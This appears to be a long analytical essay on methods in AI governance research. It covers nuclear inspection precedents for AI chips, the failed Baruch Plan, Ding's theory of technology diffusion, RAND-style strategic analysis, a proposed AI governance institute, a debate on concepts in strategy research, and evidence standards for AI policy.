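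The best candidate for a smoking gun is the protocol's rule that countries must declare non-nuclear buildings on the same site as a nuclear facility. Iraq had hidden part of its programme in buildings next to declared nuclear facilities. Better relations between the great powers wouldn't explain why governments chose this rule. A sceptic could reply that any careful official might have thought of it, which would weaken the evidence. Collier accepts that the same evidence can count as a different test for researchers who start from different assumptions.

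A doubly decisive test would confirm that Iraq was the cause and rule out every other explanation. No evidence in Baker's account does this, and Collier says that such evidence is rare in social science. At about the same time, the agency caught North Korea submitting false reports, and South Africa gave inspectors experience by cooperating with them after it gave up its bomb programme. Most histories put much more weight on Iraq. The three explanations are compatible, because Iraq could have been the main shock while the other two countries added to the pressure.

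### Baker on inspecting AI chips

The claim about Iraq matters to Baker's advice on AI. If governments tighten inspections after a scare, they should set up a limited system for AI early and make it easy to strengthen.

Baker considers rules for training AI models on large numbers of specialised chips. Each chip would contain a mechanism, such as a tamper-evident log, to help inspectors check how people have used it. Inspectors would visit data centres to confirm that the chips were there and unaltered.

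For each obstacle that such inspections would probably face, Baker looks for a nuclear agreement that overcame a problem at least as hard. Companies and governments may not want to reveal where their data centres are, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where they kept their nuclear weapons. Companies and governments may also worry that inspectors will steal secrets, but under the New START treaty, inspectors counted the warheads on a missile while a soft cover hid their design. Baker's rough calculations suggest that visits to AI data centres would cost about the same as, or less than, the nuclear inspections that countries already accept. The IAEA spent about $150 million on verification in 2022.

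Inspectors could also borrow the agency's sampling methods. If a tenth of the declared chips in a large data centre were missing, inspectors who checked 22 at random would have about a 90 per cent chance of noticing. If only 1 per cent were missing, they would have to check about 230 for the same chance.

Baker's inference holds only if dangerous AI depends on equipment scarce enough to count. If developers could train equally dangerous models on ordinary computers, counting specialised chips would miss them. Chips have one advantage over uranium here, because the most advanced ones come from a highly concentrated supply chain.

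Inspectors would also need a way to learn what the chips had been doing without learning the company's secrets. Nuclear history is little help here, because nuclear inspectors never had to establish what a computer had calculated. They can find traces of uranium near an illegal enrichment plant, but a forbidden training run leaves no obvious equivalent. Baker acknowledges this and makes the optimistic conclusion conditional on further research. So the history is evidence that governments might accept inspections, but not that the inspections would work.

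The good record of the strongest nuclear systems is also limited evidence that they catch cheating, because few countries have tried to cheat them. If a system has caught three cheats out of three, its chance of missing one could still be as high as 63 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The record also leaves out any violations that nobody detected. Baker argues that there are probably few of these, since countries that build nuclear weapons usually want others to know.

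### The plan to give the bomb to the United Nations

In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) study an agreement that governments never reached. They concentrate on the years from 1944 to 1951, when people seriously discussed giving up atomic bombs and, for most of that period, only the United States had them.

In March 1946 a group of experts working for the State Department, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, proposed a new United Nations authority. It would own the world's uranium and other raw materials for bombs and run every activity with a military use. The United States would hand over its bombs in stages.

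The financier Bernard Baruch presented a tougher version to the United Nations in June. Countries would lose their veto over the punishment of violators. The first step would be a survey of Soviet resources, so the Soviet Union would reveal secrets before the United States gave up anything important. A few days later, the Soviet Union proposed that every country destroy its atomic bombs within three months after a treaty took effect, although only the United States had any. In December, ten countries voted for Baruch's plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

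Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that if a technology is frightening enough, and politics unsettled enough, powerful people may support proposals that would normally look naive. But that support can be shallow. By mid-1946, they write, the American government had lost whatever hope it had and, like the Soviet Union, was negotiating for propaganda. Some supporters had come to favor cooperation for practical reasons. Secretary of State James Byrnes, for instance, moved towards it after finding that the bomb wasn't helping him bargain with the Soviets.

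The original plan also relied on a mistaken technical belief that the new authority could "denature" nuclear fuel so that nobody could use it in a bomb. An AI treaty that depended on an unproven way of making models safe could fail for the same reason.

These conclusions apply to AI only if leaders will fear it roughly as much as they feared the bomb after Hiroshima. Zaidi and Dafoe list several reasons to doubt this. The dangers of AI are harder to see, and the world may get no comparable demonstration before governments have to act. Private companies develop most AI and already make money from it, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology in its early decades. A country gains little from more nuclear weapons once it can reliably retaliate after an attack, but there is no obvious point at which better AI stops being useful.

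But some of the differences make agreement on AI look easier. Zaidi and Dafoe thought in 2021 that the great powers knew more about each other than they had in 1946, and that their interests were less opposed. So a long list of differences is not a reason to be more pessimistic about AI than the history suggests.

They also warn that the episode is a single observation, which one large shock could have changed, and that the outcome shouldn't be the main evidence. They look instead at how people formed beliefs and responded to information. This gives them more to study, but it can't show how often such negotiations fail.

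Others have drawn firmer lessons from the outcome. In the early 1970s, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan* offered the reasons for the plan's failure as guidance for the next round of talks on limiting missiles. *Cold War to Code War*, by the campaign group ControlAI, blames countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty and calls for AI agreements that make giving it up easier. Signore Galilei's blog post *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be more feasible than a single monopoly on a dangerous technology, but acknowledges uncertainty about which lessons matter most.

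These lessons differ, and we can't tell from the failure of the Baruch Plan which is right. Zaidi and Dafoe think the failure had more than enough causes. Governments had conflicting interests around the world, and mistrust had been growing since early 1945. If so, neither fixing the sovereignty problem alone nor making the plan less ambitious would have saved it.

### Ding on who gains from a new technology

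The political scientist Jeffrey Ding studies how new technologies help some countries overtake others. He told a podcast from the Brussels research institute ECIPE (2025) that he began studying historical cases to find lessons for competition over AI. That research led to his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024).

In *Tomorrow's Electricity*, a review for the International Monetary Fund, Wellisz (2024) explains Ding's argument that broad adoption of general-purpose technologies matters more to a country's rise than inventing first and dominating a few leading industries, the explanation many scholars had favored. General-purpose technologies, such as electricity, have many uses, keep improving and lead to further inventions in the industries that adopt them. They spread faster in some countries than in others, partly because some countries train many more people who can put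 them to ordinary use.

Ding traces this through three industrial revolutions. In the first, Britain pulled ahead because its mechanics spread machinery through many trades. In the second, Germany led in chemicals and made nearly nine-tenths of the world's synthetic dyes by 1913. But the United States overtook Britain as the leading economic power, which Ding attributes to the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts through American industry, with mechanical engineers to use them. In the third, Japan dominated memory chips and consumer electronics in the 1980s, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. It didn't, and Ding argues that this was because American businesses adopted computers more widely. In the book's statistical analysis, countries with more training in software engineering tended to make more use of computers.

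Japan is the most useful case because the two theories predict different results. If dominating new industries were enough, Japan should have overtaken the United States. But Japan's property and share prices also collapsed in the early 1990s, which damaged its banks and could explain much of its slow growth. One hoop test for Ding's account is whether American productivity grew faster in industries that used computers, and not only in those that made them. It did after 1995, notably in retailing. Passing this test leaves his explanation plausible but doesn't show that it mattered more than the damage to Japan's banks.

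Ding infers that governments worry too much about who makes the next AI breakthrough and too little about training people to apply it. Ding also argued in an interview with The Wire China that the United States is better than China at spreading important technologies.

This inference holds only if AI spreads as earlier technologies did, through large numbers of skilled people adapting it to their own industries. If AI systems can do much of the adapting themselves, a shortage of engineers will matter less. A lead in AI could also reinforce itself if AI speeds up AI research, as in METR's forecasting model. Machine tools helped people make better machine tools, but engineers still had to do the research. Ding's advice is therefore stronger if AI remains a tool that businesses adopt gradually than if AI research becomes largely automatic.

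### How the comparison affects the policy

Most people compare AI with older things much less carefully than these researchers do. Maas's *AI is Like…*, written for the Institute for Law & AI, lists 55 analogies for AI, including a brain, a weapon, a slave, a stochastic parrot and the new electricity. Each draws attention to some problems and away from others. In copyright lawsuits, for example, artists have described image generators as collage tools that store compressed copies of their work. Some of their opponents instead compare the generators to an art inspector who only takes measurements, a comparison that would make copying much harder to prove.

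Analogies influence people's opinions but don't fully determine them. Maas cites an experiment in which people who read about crime as a "beast" favoured tougher policing, while those who read about it as a "virus" put more emphasis on public health. Most of the "virus" group still chose law and order, but by a smaller majority than the "beast" group.

Suppose a company has trained a model much more capable than any before it, and a government has to decide what to do. Its officials might choose quite different policies depending on the comparison they start from:

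| Comparison | Policy | What would have to be similar | An important difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Guard the model's weights, limit who may build others like it and negotiate inspections | Few can build it, and one misuse could kill vast numbers of people | Ordinary businesses use AI every day, and software is easy to copy |
| Civil aviation | Certify the model before release and investigate every accident | Accidents are small enough to learn from | One model has far more uses than one aircraft |
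| Electricity | Release it widely, set technical standards and train people to use it | Most harm is local and most benefits come from wide use | AI can plan and act on its own |

The lesson drawn from aviation depends on which part of its history one has in mind. Zaidi and Dafoe call aviation the next-best comparison after nuclear technology, but they mean the proposals between 1920 and 1945 to put it under international control. Some people then wanted an international air force because they thought bombers could destroy civilisation. Someone thinking of modern airline safety will draw a very different lesson.

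People often use analogies because they make something unfamiliar seem manageable, or "tame" it, as a Rockefeller Foundation essay puts it. As a safeguard, Richard Neustadt and Ernest May advised government officials in *Thinking in Time* (1986) to write down the likenesses and differences before reasoning from a past case, and to separate what is known from what is unclear and what is presumed.

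One of their examples was the swine flu scare of 1976. After a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died, American officials thought of the influenza of 1918, which had killed tens of millions, and decided to vaccinate the whole country. The virus seemed related to the one from 1918, but it had not spread beyond the base, and doctors now had antibiotics for the pneumonia that had killed many of the earlier victims. The pandemic never came, and the government stopped the vaccinations after reports that the vaccine could cause a paralysing illness. By then, more than 40 million people had received it. The officials couldn't have used a list to predict whether a pandemic was coming, but making one might have persuaded them to produce the vaccine and wait before using it.

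Baker's appendix contains such a list, with a separate heading for factors that could be either similarities or differences, such as how many sites inspectors would have to visit. Maas adds that we should ask what other comparison was possible, what it would have revealed, and which institution would gain authority if people accepted the proposed analogy. The last question is useful when a company or a ministry proposes the analogy.

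### Choosing cases fairly

A critic could object that historians choose the cases that suit them. Someone who wants a treaty can write about test bans, while someone who thinks treaties are hopeless can write about the failed Baruch Plan of 1946. Careful process tracing doesn't answer this objection, because each case study could be accurate even if the selection is biased.

Researchers can reduce the problem by stating a rule for selecting cases before they study them. For example, they could include every technology for which a major government formally proposed international control in the twentieth century. Zaidi and Dafoe do give reasons for choosing nuclear technology, including that people recognised its power immediately and that many thought it threatened human existence. These are good reasons for someone who expects AI to share those features, but someone who expects AI to resemble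 electricity would have chosen another case.

Ding had less freedom because historians had already identified the three industrial revolutions, but he still had some choice in deciding which technology mattered most in each. A researcher who knows that the United States came out ahead could pick machine tools over chemicals for that reason. To guard against this, the researcher could ask other historians to name each period's general-purpose technologies from written criteria, without telling them what theory is being tested.

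Negative cases, in which the expected result didn't happen, are also important. Baker has good reason to study nuclear agreements, because governments have tried verification there more often than anywhere else. But this choice leaves out fields where governments failed to set up verification at all. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining it. Negotiators spent years drafting an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, partly to protect the secrets of its drug companies and its defence research. AI may resemble biology more than nuclear physics in this respect, since a laboratory or data centre can look the same from outside whether its work is harmless or dangerous.

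Base rates, meaning how often something happens across similar cases, also help. Baker cites a count of seven countries that pursued nuclear weapons while belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Only North Korea is known to have obtained them, and it announced its withdrawal from the treaty first. The other six cases are evidence against the view that cheats usually succeed, but they don't show that inspections stopped those countries. Israel bombed Syria's reactor, war exposed Iraq's programme, and South Korea gave way to American pressure. A government that expected AI inspections to have the same success rate would also have to consider who would use military force against violators, or what could replace it.

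## What does strategic analysis contribute?

Strategic analysts take on questions before anyone has much evidence or an agreed model. For example, there has never been a treaty limiting advanced AI, so nobody has data on what governments would do if a rival secretly broke one, but diplomats who negotiate such a treaty will have to think about it. Strategic analysts decide which problems deserve attention, choose intermediate goals, and work out how an adversary would respond. Models of AI races describe an adversary's responses precisely, but someone first has to decide that racing is the problem.

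### Deciding what to work on

In 2019 Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson published *A Case for Strategy Research* for Convergence, an organisation that planned to do such research. They define it as "high-level research on how to best achieve a high-level goal" and place it between research on values and research on tactics. Someone who cares about the distant future might adopt the goal of minimising existential risk. A strategist then asks how to divide money and people among the risks, and may conclude that competition over AI needs attention first. Someone working on tactics asks how the American and Chinese governments could come to trust each other about AI. People who skip strategy research still have a strategy, but they haven't examined it, and may assume, for instance, that they should tell influential people about anything that seems important.

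Rozendal and colleagues expect progress at each level to follow an S-shaped curve. Progress is slow at first because people who are unsure of their goals ask irrelevant questions, and nobody has yet separated the problems. It speeds up when each answer raises several new questions, then slows again when the remaining questions are too hard or too specific. Rozendal and colleagues advise people to work at the highest level where new information could still change the conclusion. In 2019 they thought that, for existential risk, this level was strategy.

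Whether strategy research is worth funding depends on how often it is right. Suppose a charity has $10 million to spend on either treaty verification or security at AI companies. One does 10 units of good per million dollars and the other does 2, but the charity has no idea which. If it picks at random, it can expect 60 units. If it first spends $2 million on research that identifies the better option 80 per cent of the time, it can expect about 67 units from the remaining $8 million. If the research is right only 60 per cent of the time, it can expect about 54, which is worse than picking at random. The research has to be right at least 69 per cent of the time to be worth its cost.

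One commenter on the post doubted that researchers working without data or practical experience could do this well. The commenter wrote that if such research were still very valuable, people could point to more results from the previous five years. The commenter preferred modest projects, such as interviewing American officials about how they understand AI, but said Convergence could settle the disagreement by producing valuable strategy research within the next few years. Kristoffersson agreed, but added that foundational research may need time, much as Lakatos said of young research programmes.

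Rozendal and colleagues also argue that strategy research is less likely than direct action to do harm, because its advice is general and people can catch mistakes before acting on it. This is true of a single project, but many people may follow the same general advice, so a mistake in it could misdirect a whole field. Rozendal and colleagues acknowledge other dangers, such as revealing a new way to cause a catastrophe, or exaggerating uncertainty so much that careful people hold back and careless ones take the lead.

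### From four scenarios to 400 questions

Convergence Analysis' 2020 follow-up, *four components of strategy research*, lists "mapping the space" as the first component. Barnett and Scher (2025) draw such a map in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that considers human extinction likely if companies soon build AI far more capable than people.

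They describe four ways the world might respond to advanced AI. Countries could build an "off switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI projects everywhere, and later use it to halt development. The American government could race to build superintelligent AI first and then control everyone else's. Private companies could carry on with little regulation, much as they did in 2025. Or countries could keep one another's AI weak by threatening to sabotage any project that gets too far ahead. Barnett and Scher rate each scenario on four risks, the last of which is that the world gets stuck with something terrible, such as a permanent global dictatorship:

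| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| American national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threats of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The halt is rated at least as safe as every alternative on all four risks, so no weighting of those risks could put another scenario ahead. The comparison therefore depends heavily on the ratings, which Barnett and Scher based on their own analysis. They also seem to have rated a halt that countries have already achieved. They list the difficulty of achieving one as a drawback, but they don't raise any of the risk ratings to account for it. A government that thought an attempt had a 70 per cent chance of failing would also want to know how dangerous the world would be after a failed attempt.

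The agenda is more useful for its questions, about 400 in all. To find them, Barnett and Scher ask what would have to be true for each scenario to work. For example, threats of sabotage can keep AI weak only if each country can notice a rival's dangerous project and stop it before it succeeds. If the rival needs eight months, and it takes three months to detect the project and two to sabotage it, there are three months to spare. If AI speeds up research so much that the rival needs only four months, the threat no longer works.

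Each part of that condition raises further questions. One is how much computing power a dangerous system needs, because a huge training run is fairly easy to spot and disrupt, but a little extra training on an existing model might be almost invisible. Another is how good security should be, because it has to keep terrorists from stealing the system while still letting rival governments see what is going on and interfere. Others are whether sabotage can work repeatedly or each side will repair its weaknesses until no methods are left, and whether any leader would order an attack on another great power's data centres.

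Answering these questions takes different kinds of research. Engineers can measure trends in computing power and historians can study past sabotage, although Barnett and Scher warn that governments have probably classified much of the evidence. Researchers can also use the questions to identify intermediate goals. For instance, if the major powers began tracking the location of every AI chip now, building a secret data centre later would be harder. That would help with both sabotage threats and an agreed halt, so people who prefer different scenarios could support it.

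Barnett and Scher do well on the first of the four tests because they list their background assumptions and say who they are. But they rely on other works to argue for the most important assumption, that loss of control is the default outcome. A reader who rejects it will be less worried about a national project but could still use many of the questions. Observations can also count against parts of the plan. For example, if developers learned to build dangerous systems with few chips, the halt and the threats of sabotage would be much harder to sustain.

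### What Wohlstetter learned from air bases

American strategists had very little evidence about nuclear war in the late 1940s. Wallsten uses their work as a precedent for AI governance because it shows how people can develop ideas about a new strategic problem, not because AI resembles a bomb. In 1945, the political scientist Bernard Brodie had concluded that armed forces would now exist mainly to prevent a catastrophic war rather than to win one. RAND became an independent non-profit in 1948 and brought mathematicians, economists and engineers together to work out the implications.

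Albert Wohlstetter's study of air bases is a good example of how strategic analysts worked. In 1951 the Air Force wanted advice on overseas bases for its bombers, and RAND gave the problem to Wohlstetter, who had trained as a logician. He and his colleagues considered how far each base was from its supplies and from Soviet bombers, instead of just looking for the cheapest bases within reach of Soviet targets. The distance from Soviet bombers mattered because a base close to the enemy is also easy for the enemy to attack.

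They then compared how much several complete systems would cost to do the same damage, including the cost of bombers lost on the ground. Bombers stationed overseas had short flights, but a surprise attack could destroy most of them before they took off. Bombers that stayed in the United States and refuelled in the air were much safer, but needed a very expensive fleet of tankers. The study recommended keeping the bombers at home and using overseas bases only for brief refuelling stops. After dozens of briefings, the Air Force adopted much of this advice.

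The study also changed what strategists counted. A country deters an attack with the weapons it could still use afterwards, which strategists came to call its second-strike capability. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1959), Wohlstetter listed the obstacles that a retaliating force has to overcome: it must survive the attack, receive the order, reach enemy territory, get past the defences and destroy its targets. Some invented numbers show why this matters:

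| | Bombers overseas | Bombers at home |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 500 | 300 |
| Survive it | 75 (15%) | 210 (70%) |
| Receive the order and take off | 60 (80%) | 168 (80%) |
| Get past the defences | 42 (70%) | 101 (60%) |

The smaller force is the better deterrent, and it also makes a crisis less dangerous. If each side could destroy the other's bombers by striking first, each would be tempted to do so, partly from fear that the other was about to strike. Strategists called the absence of that temptation "crisis stability."

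Wallsten credits RAND and its associates with much of the vocabulary that made nuclear governance possible, and says that the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty rested on it. A clearer example is the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences. A defence can threaten a rival's ability to retaliate, though most people would think it harmless, so the treaty makes little sense without the idea of a second strike.

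It is harder to show that RAND was necessary for this. Brodie was at Yale when he wrote about deterrence in 1945, and Thomas Schelling, who explained how countries bargain by threatening force, spent most of his career at universities. Wallsten accepts that nobody will ever know whether the same ideas would have emerged without RAND.

### Where the approach failed

Wohlstetter's method starts with what an enemy could do. This is a sensible way to decide where to put bombers, but analysts can easily slip into assuming that the enemy will do it. In the late 1950s many American strategists expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years, and until 1961 Americans debated how to respond to a Soviet lead that did not exist. By that autumn, satellite photographs had helped American intelligence cut its estimate of the number of missiles in place to between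 10 and 25.

The failure in Vietnam was much worse. Wallsten cites Alex Abella's history of RAND, *Soldiers of Reason* (2008), which blames it on the assumption that people behave rationally and predictably. American officials hoped that gradually increasing the bombing of North Vietnam would persuade its leaders to stop supporting the war in the south. The idea owed something to Schelling's account of force as a form of bargaining. Yet according to Fred Kaplan's *The Wizards of Armageddon* (1983), another of Wallsten's sources, when a Pentagon official asked Schelling how such a campaign should work, the two of them couldn't think of a demand that the bombing would make North Vietnam obey, or say how the United States would know it had obeyed. The bombing began in March 1965 and lasted more than three years without achieving its aim.

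A calculating enemy can still refuse to give in if it cares far more about the outcome than its opponent supposes. The strategists therefore needed to know how much the war meant to the people fighting it, and RAND had some evidence from interviews with prisoners and defectors. The first team of interviewers reported that the Viet Cong, the communist fighters in the south, were disciplined and believed in their cause. Leon Gouré, who took over the project, told officials that bombing was wearing down the fighters' morale, and officials were much keener to hear this. RAND had combined strategic reasoning with interviews, but nobody made sure that the unwelcome findings got as much attention as the welcome ones.

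Wallsten draws on other histories to raise two further problems. Eric Schlosser's *Command and Control* (2013) describes how close the American arsenal came to serious accidents, and how engineers prevented them more by improvising and learning from near misses than by following strategic theory. The other problem is that RAND's researchers greatly influenced policy without answering to voters.

Some of the Cold War strategists' ideas depended on conditions that AI doesn't share. Schelling had in mind two main powers that could roughly observe each other's weapons, whereas AI involves many countries and companies whose capabilities are hard to see. Strategists mostly focused on two sides because they faced one main enemy. Wallsten attributes this focus partly to the mathematics of the time, which he says was largely limited to two players. He slightly overstates that limit, since John Nash's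 1950 work on equilibrium covered any number of players.

### A RAND for AI governance?

Wallsten wants AI companies and foundations to fund a new institute with about fourteen resident scholars. A $250 million endowment would cover its costs of roughly $12 million a year. Donors would have no board seats, no veto over research and no way to take their money back. The institute would be outside Washington and Brussels to keep the scholars away from daily politics.

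The scholars would start by defining terms. Wallsten counts at least four meanings of "AI safety" and thinks summits fail partly because participants are discussing different problems. The scholars would then assess every year whether companies' safety policies constrain their behavior, maintain a library of formal models of AI competition, prepare scenarios for regulators, and establish the facts after a governance failure.

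The finances look tight but possible. Spending $12 million a year from a $250 million endowment means withdrawing 4.8 per cent a year, so the investments would have to earn that much on top of inflation for the institute to last for ever. Independence is harder to guarantee. An endowment prevents donors from cutting off the money, but the founders still choose the first board and write its rules, and Wallsten acknowledges that their preferences could shape the institute for decades.

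Wallsten also thinks the institute wouldn't need access to AI companies' models or data, because Schelling and Wohlstetter didn't need enriched uranium to develop their theories. The comparison may hold for Schelling, but Wohlstetter's team needed detailed Air Force information about aircraft, bases and supply costs, much of it secret. An institute that relied on public documents could analyse incentives and treaties, but it would struggle to produce anything like the study of air bases. To find out how long a company could hide a powerful model from its rivals, for example, researchers would probably need to know how the company tests and stores its models.

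Wallsten wants the institute's founders to redesign or abandon it if it has not informed a single policy decision after five years. But influence is a poor measure of quality, and RAND's work on Vietnam would have easily met this condition. Wallsten also wants external reviewers, who would have to assess whether the advice was right as well as whether anyone used it.

In "Why This Might Be Wrong", Wallsten describes several objections. Regulation can protect large companies from smaller competitors. Some kinds of control may be impossible, because governments can't restrict AI without restricting computing in general. Despite American export limits, for example, smugglers moved at least $1 billion worth of restricted chips into China in a few months of 2025. These are good reasons to doubt particular policies, but they are weak arguments against an institute that studies whether governance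 works, because it could investigate them.

One objection to funding strategic analysis is that governments may be able to adapt existing measures, such as aviation safety rules and arms inspections, in which case the money would be better spent on carrying out familiar ideas well. Another is that several smaller research groups might be better than one. Wallsten replies that the field has too few researchers to divide among several groups yet, and that nuclear strategy came mainly from a single institution, but the careers of Brodie and Schelling weaken the second point.

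The most basic objection is that a problem nobody can define may not exist. Nuclear weapons were a distinct technology held by a few governments, while AI has millions of users and a wide range of possible effects. People may have to govern it as they have the internet, through technical standards, competition and piecemeal laws. Wallsten notes that this approach left problems that democracies have spent two decades trying to fix.

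Wallsten responds that the institute would cost far less than needing its ideas and not having them. Ten years of work would cost about $120 million. If good ideas about AI governance were worth $10 billion, the institute would justify that cost by raising the chance of having them in time by 1.2 percentage points. But nobody knows how much the ideas are worth or how much the institute would raise that chance, and the same argument would support many other research projects. RAND's vocabulary took about fifteen years to develop, and Barnett and Scher think that AI smarter than the smartest people might arrive in the 2020s or 2030s. If they are right, an institute that needs a decade could finish too late.

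### Do strategists need new concepts?

Wallsten's hope for a shared vocabulary raises the question of where useful concepts come from, which Richard Ngo debated with another researcher on LessWrong around the end of 2025. Ngo thinks strategy research about the distant future has mostly produced a thin ontology, where an ontology is the set of basic concepts a field uses to describe its subject. In Ngo's view, people should stop trying to produce strategy research and do the kind of work that has produced powerful concepts in the past, such as inventing a theory like probability or information theory, founding an empirical science, or doing political philosophy.

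A concept can be thin because it is vague. Even "extinction" is less clear than it seems. Ngo asks whether humans would be extinct if they had all uploaded their minds to computers or changed themselves genetically into something else. "Lock-in" is even vaguer. Ngo expects that neither "yes" nor "no" will turn out to be a very good answer to whether the values that rule the future will be locked in. A precise concept can also be useless. Anyone can invent a personality test with exact scores, but the scores may be unrelated to anything else known about people.

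The other researcher replied with a list of important ideas that needed no new concepts. The main one was the argument that AI might take over because it will become much smarter than people, will have different goals, and so will try to take power. People may need special concepts to prevent this, but not to see the danger. Some of the other ideas on the list, such as the risk that a small group will use AI to seize power, were developed in large part after 2019, which partly answers the commenter who wanted to see results from strategy research.

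Ngo draws the opposite conclusion from the argument about AI takeover. In Ngo's view, the argument mattered because it came with a set of connected concepts, such as instrumental convergence, the idea that power would be useful to systems with very different goals. The theory of evolution also relies on a concept that can be stated in one sentence, fitness, and that concept still changed biology. Ngo says the test is whether the concepts work together to produce good explanations and predictions.

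Second-strike capability fits Ngo's description well. It is easy to define, and together with crisis stability it changed what people counted and which treaties seemed sensible. But Wohlstetter developed the concept while working on the practical question of where to put bombers, not while trying to invent a new ontology. So Ngo may be right about which ideas last but wrong to steer people away from strategy research, since a specific strategic problem can be a good source of them. The example also suggests that Wallsten's scholars should begin with a concrete case rather than a list of definitions.

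The other researcher also objected that Ngo tends to assume the unclear cases are the important ones. Ngo expects that if someone seizes power with AI, people will often disagree about whether the humans or the AI were responsible. The other researcher replied that the clear cases are quite likely too, and need different remedies. Better training might stop an AI from seeking power for itself, but it would not stop a general who wants to rule a country. Ngo conceded that the claim about responsibility still needed a full argument.

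### Acting without certainty

They also disagreed about how much people need to understand before they act. Ngo pointed out that a single overlooked consideration can reverse a conclusion about what is good or bad. For example, people in AI safety may have sped up the development of AI, and governance advocates may have turned the American administration against AI safety. Conclusions in physics are much harder to reverse. Relativity changed what physicists meant by space and time, but engineers kept using Newton's mechanics for almost everything. The other researcher agreed that someone would need deep understanding to be more than 90 per cent sure of a catastrophe, but said that much lower probabilities are enough to justify action.

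A simple calculation shows that each of them has a point. Suppose a catastrophe would cost 100, and a safeguard that costs 1 would halve its probability. The safeguard is worthwhile if the initial probability is above 2 per cent. If there is a 40 per cent chance that the safeguard would instead raise the probability by half, the threshold rises to 10 per cent. If that chance is 50 per cent, the safeguard isn't worthwhile however likely the catastrophe is. Strategists can therefore act while they are very unsure how large a risk is, but they need a fairly good idea of whether their action will increase or reduce it.

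The other researcher thought that people often get this wrong because politics is inherently chaotic, and that better concepts might not help. Predicting what a policy would do might require simulating whole societies. Ngo answered that everything seems chaotic until someone understands it, as the planets seemed to wander across the sky until Kepler found the laws of their motion. Ngo added that the easiest way to build a simulation is to start from a good theory. The other researcher replied that some things really are chaotic, but agreed that it is unclear how much of politics is.

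Ngo's example supports both views. Astronomers understand the planets' motion extremely well, but the solar system is chaotic, so tiny errors in measuring where the planets are now make detailed predictions useless beyond some tens of millions of years. If errors in a political forecast grew tenfold every year, an analyst would need starting information ten times as accurate to forecast one year further ahead, however good the theory was.

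Even if politics is chaotic, a better theory would help analysts see how far ahead to forecast and which outcomes depend least on accidents. For example, an assassination may change a country's leader without changing where the country buys its chips. Strategists who expect chaos have good reason to prefer measures that rely on such stable facts and to keep their other plans easy to change.

### When the paper is not the main result

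Dafoe goes further and expects written plans to matter less than the people who write them. In 2020 he predicted that any blueprint for the international control of AI written many years in advance was almost certain to fail. He thought trying to write one was still useful because it would prepare researchers to advise governments. In 1946, proposals to control the atomic bomb depended on technical details, the personalities of a few officials and quarrels over Eastern Europe, which nobody could have put in a plan beforehand. Experts who already understood the subject and had the trust of officials could adapt to such things.

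Dafoe calls the usual view of research the product model, in which funders pay for an answer to a specific question, as they might pay for a vaccine. He prefers a field-building model for AI governance. He estimates that perhaps 80 per cent of the value of such research comes from building researchers' expertise, bringing in people from other subjects, training and selecting newcomers, and giving thoughtful people the authority and connections to advise those in power. He expects the findings themselves to matter more once problems become urgent and specific, as when someone has to draft the constitution of a new institution.

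The 80 per cent is Dafoe's personal estimate, and he doesn't explain how he arrived at it. If it is roughly right, someone who judges the field only by its published papers will miss most of what it produces. Papers should still be held to the same standards, because a funder who selects young researchers by their work will select the wrong ones if nobody can tell good work from bad. Dafoe advises most people to concentrate on producing good research, since expertise and contacts come from doing that.

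Expertise and contacts can also spread mistakes. In 1961 several of RAND's economists and strategists took senior posts at the Pentagon under Robert McNamara, the new defence secretary. They were the kind of trusted experts that Dafoe wants governments to have, and their confidence in analysis carried over into the planning for Vietnam. Their prestige made their advice more influential but not more accurate. The AI safety community already relies heavily on trust and reputation, so it could have the same problem.

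Expert advice is harder to check than a paper, but it can be checked. Advisers could write down dated forecasts before a negotiation or a new law, in confidence if necessary, and let someone else score them later. A government could also test Dafoe's claim about planning. It could randomly assign half of a group of officials to spend a week drafting an AI treaty, then put everyone through a simulated crisis that the drafters had not prepared for. If judges who didn't know who had drafted the treaty couldn't tell the two groups apart, the planning probably taught the drafters little.

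## How much evidence should policymakers wait for?

Governments often have to decide on rules for AI before researchers agree on how dangerous it is. In 2024, while California's governor, Gavin Newsom, was considering the AI bill SB-1047, Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress wrote to him that there was little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties. Newsom vetoed the bill and said that California's approach had to be based on empirical evidence and science. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, reported that many people were suddenly calling for "evidence-based policy". Many of them doubted that AI would ever cause a catastrophe, and the newsletter interpreted their calls to mean that governments should not act on such risks until researchers knew more.

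### The case for evidence-based policy

Five days before the veto, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that "highly committal policy" requires evidence of risk that meets "a high evidentiary standard". The 17 researchers placed themselves between people who want strong regulation to prevent extreme risks and people who want none.

One proposal calls for research on marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond what people can already do with older tools. For example, a chatbot that explains how to make a poison adds little risk if the same instructions are just as easy to find with a search engine. The proposal also calls for a blueprint that matches possible events to responses in advance. People who disagree about whether AI will soon enable large cyberattacks might still agree on what a government should do if a model passes a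 certain hacking test.

Bommasani and colleagues didn't explain what makes a policy highly committal or how strong the evidence has to be. Courts require stronger evidence when a mistake would do more harm. A prosecutor has to prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt, while someone suing for damages usually has to show only that their claim is more likely true than false. By the same reasoning, a government should need much more evidence to ban a type of model than to make companies fill in a form.

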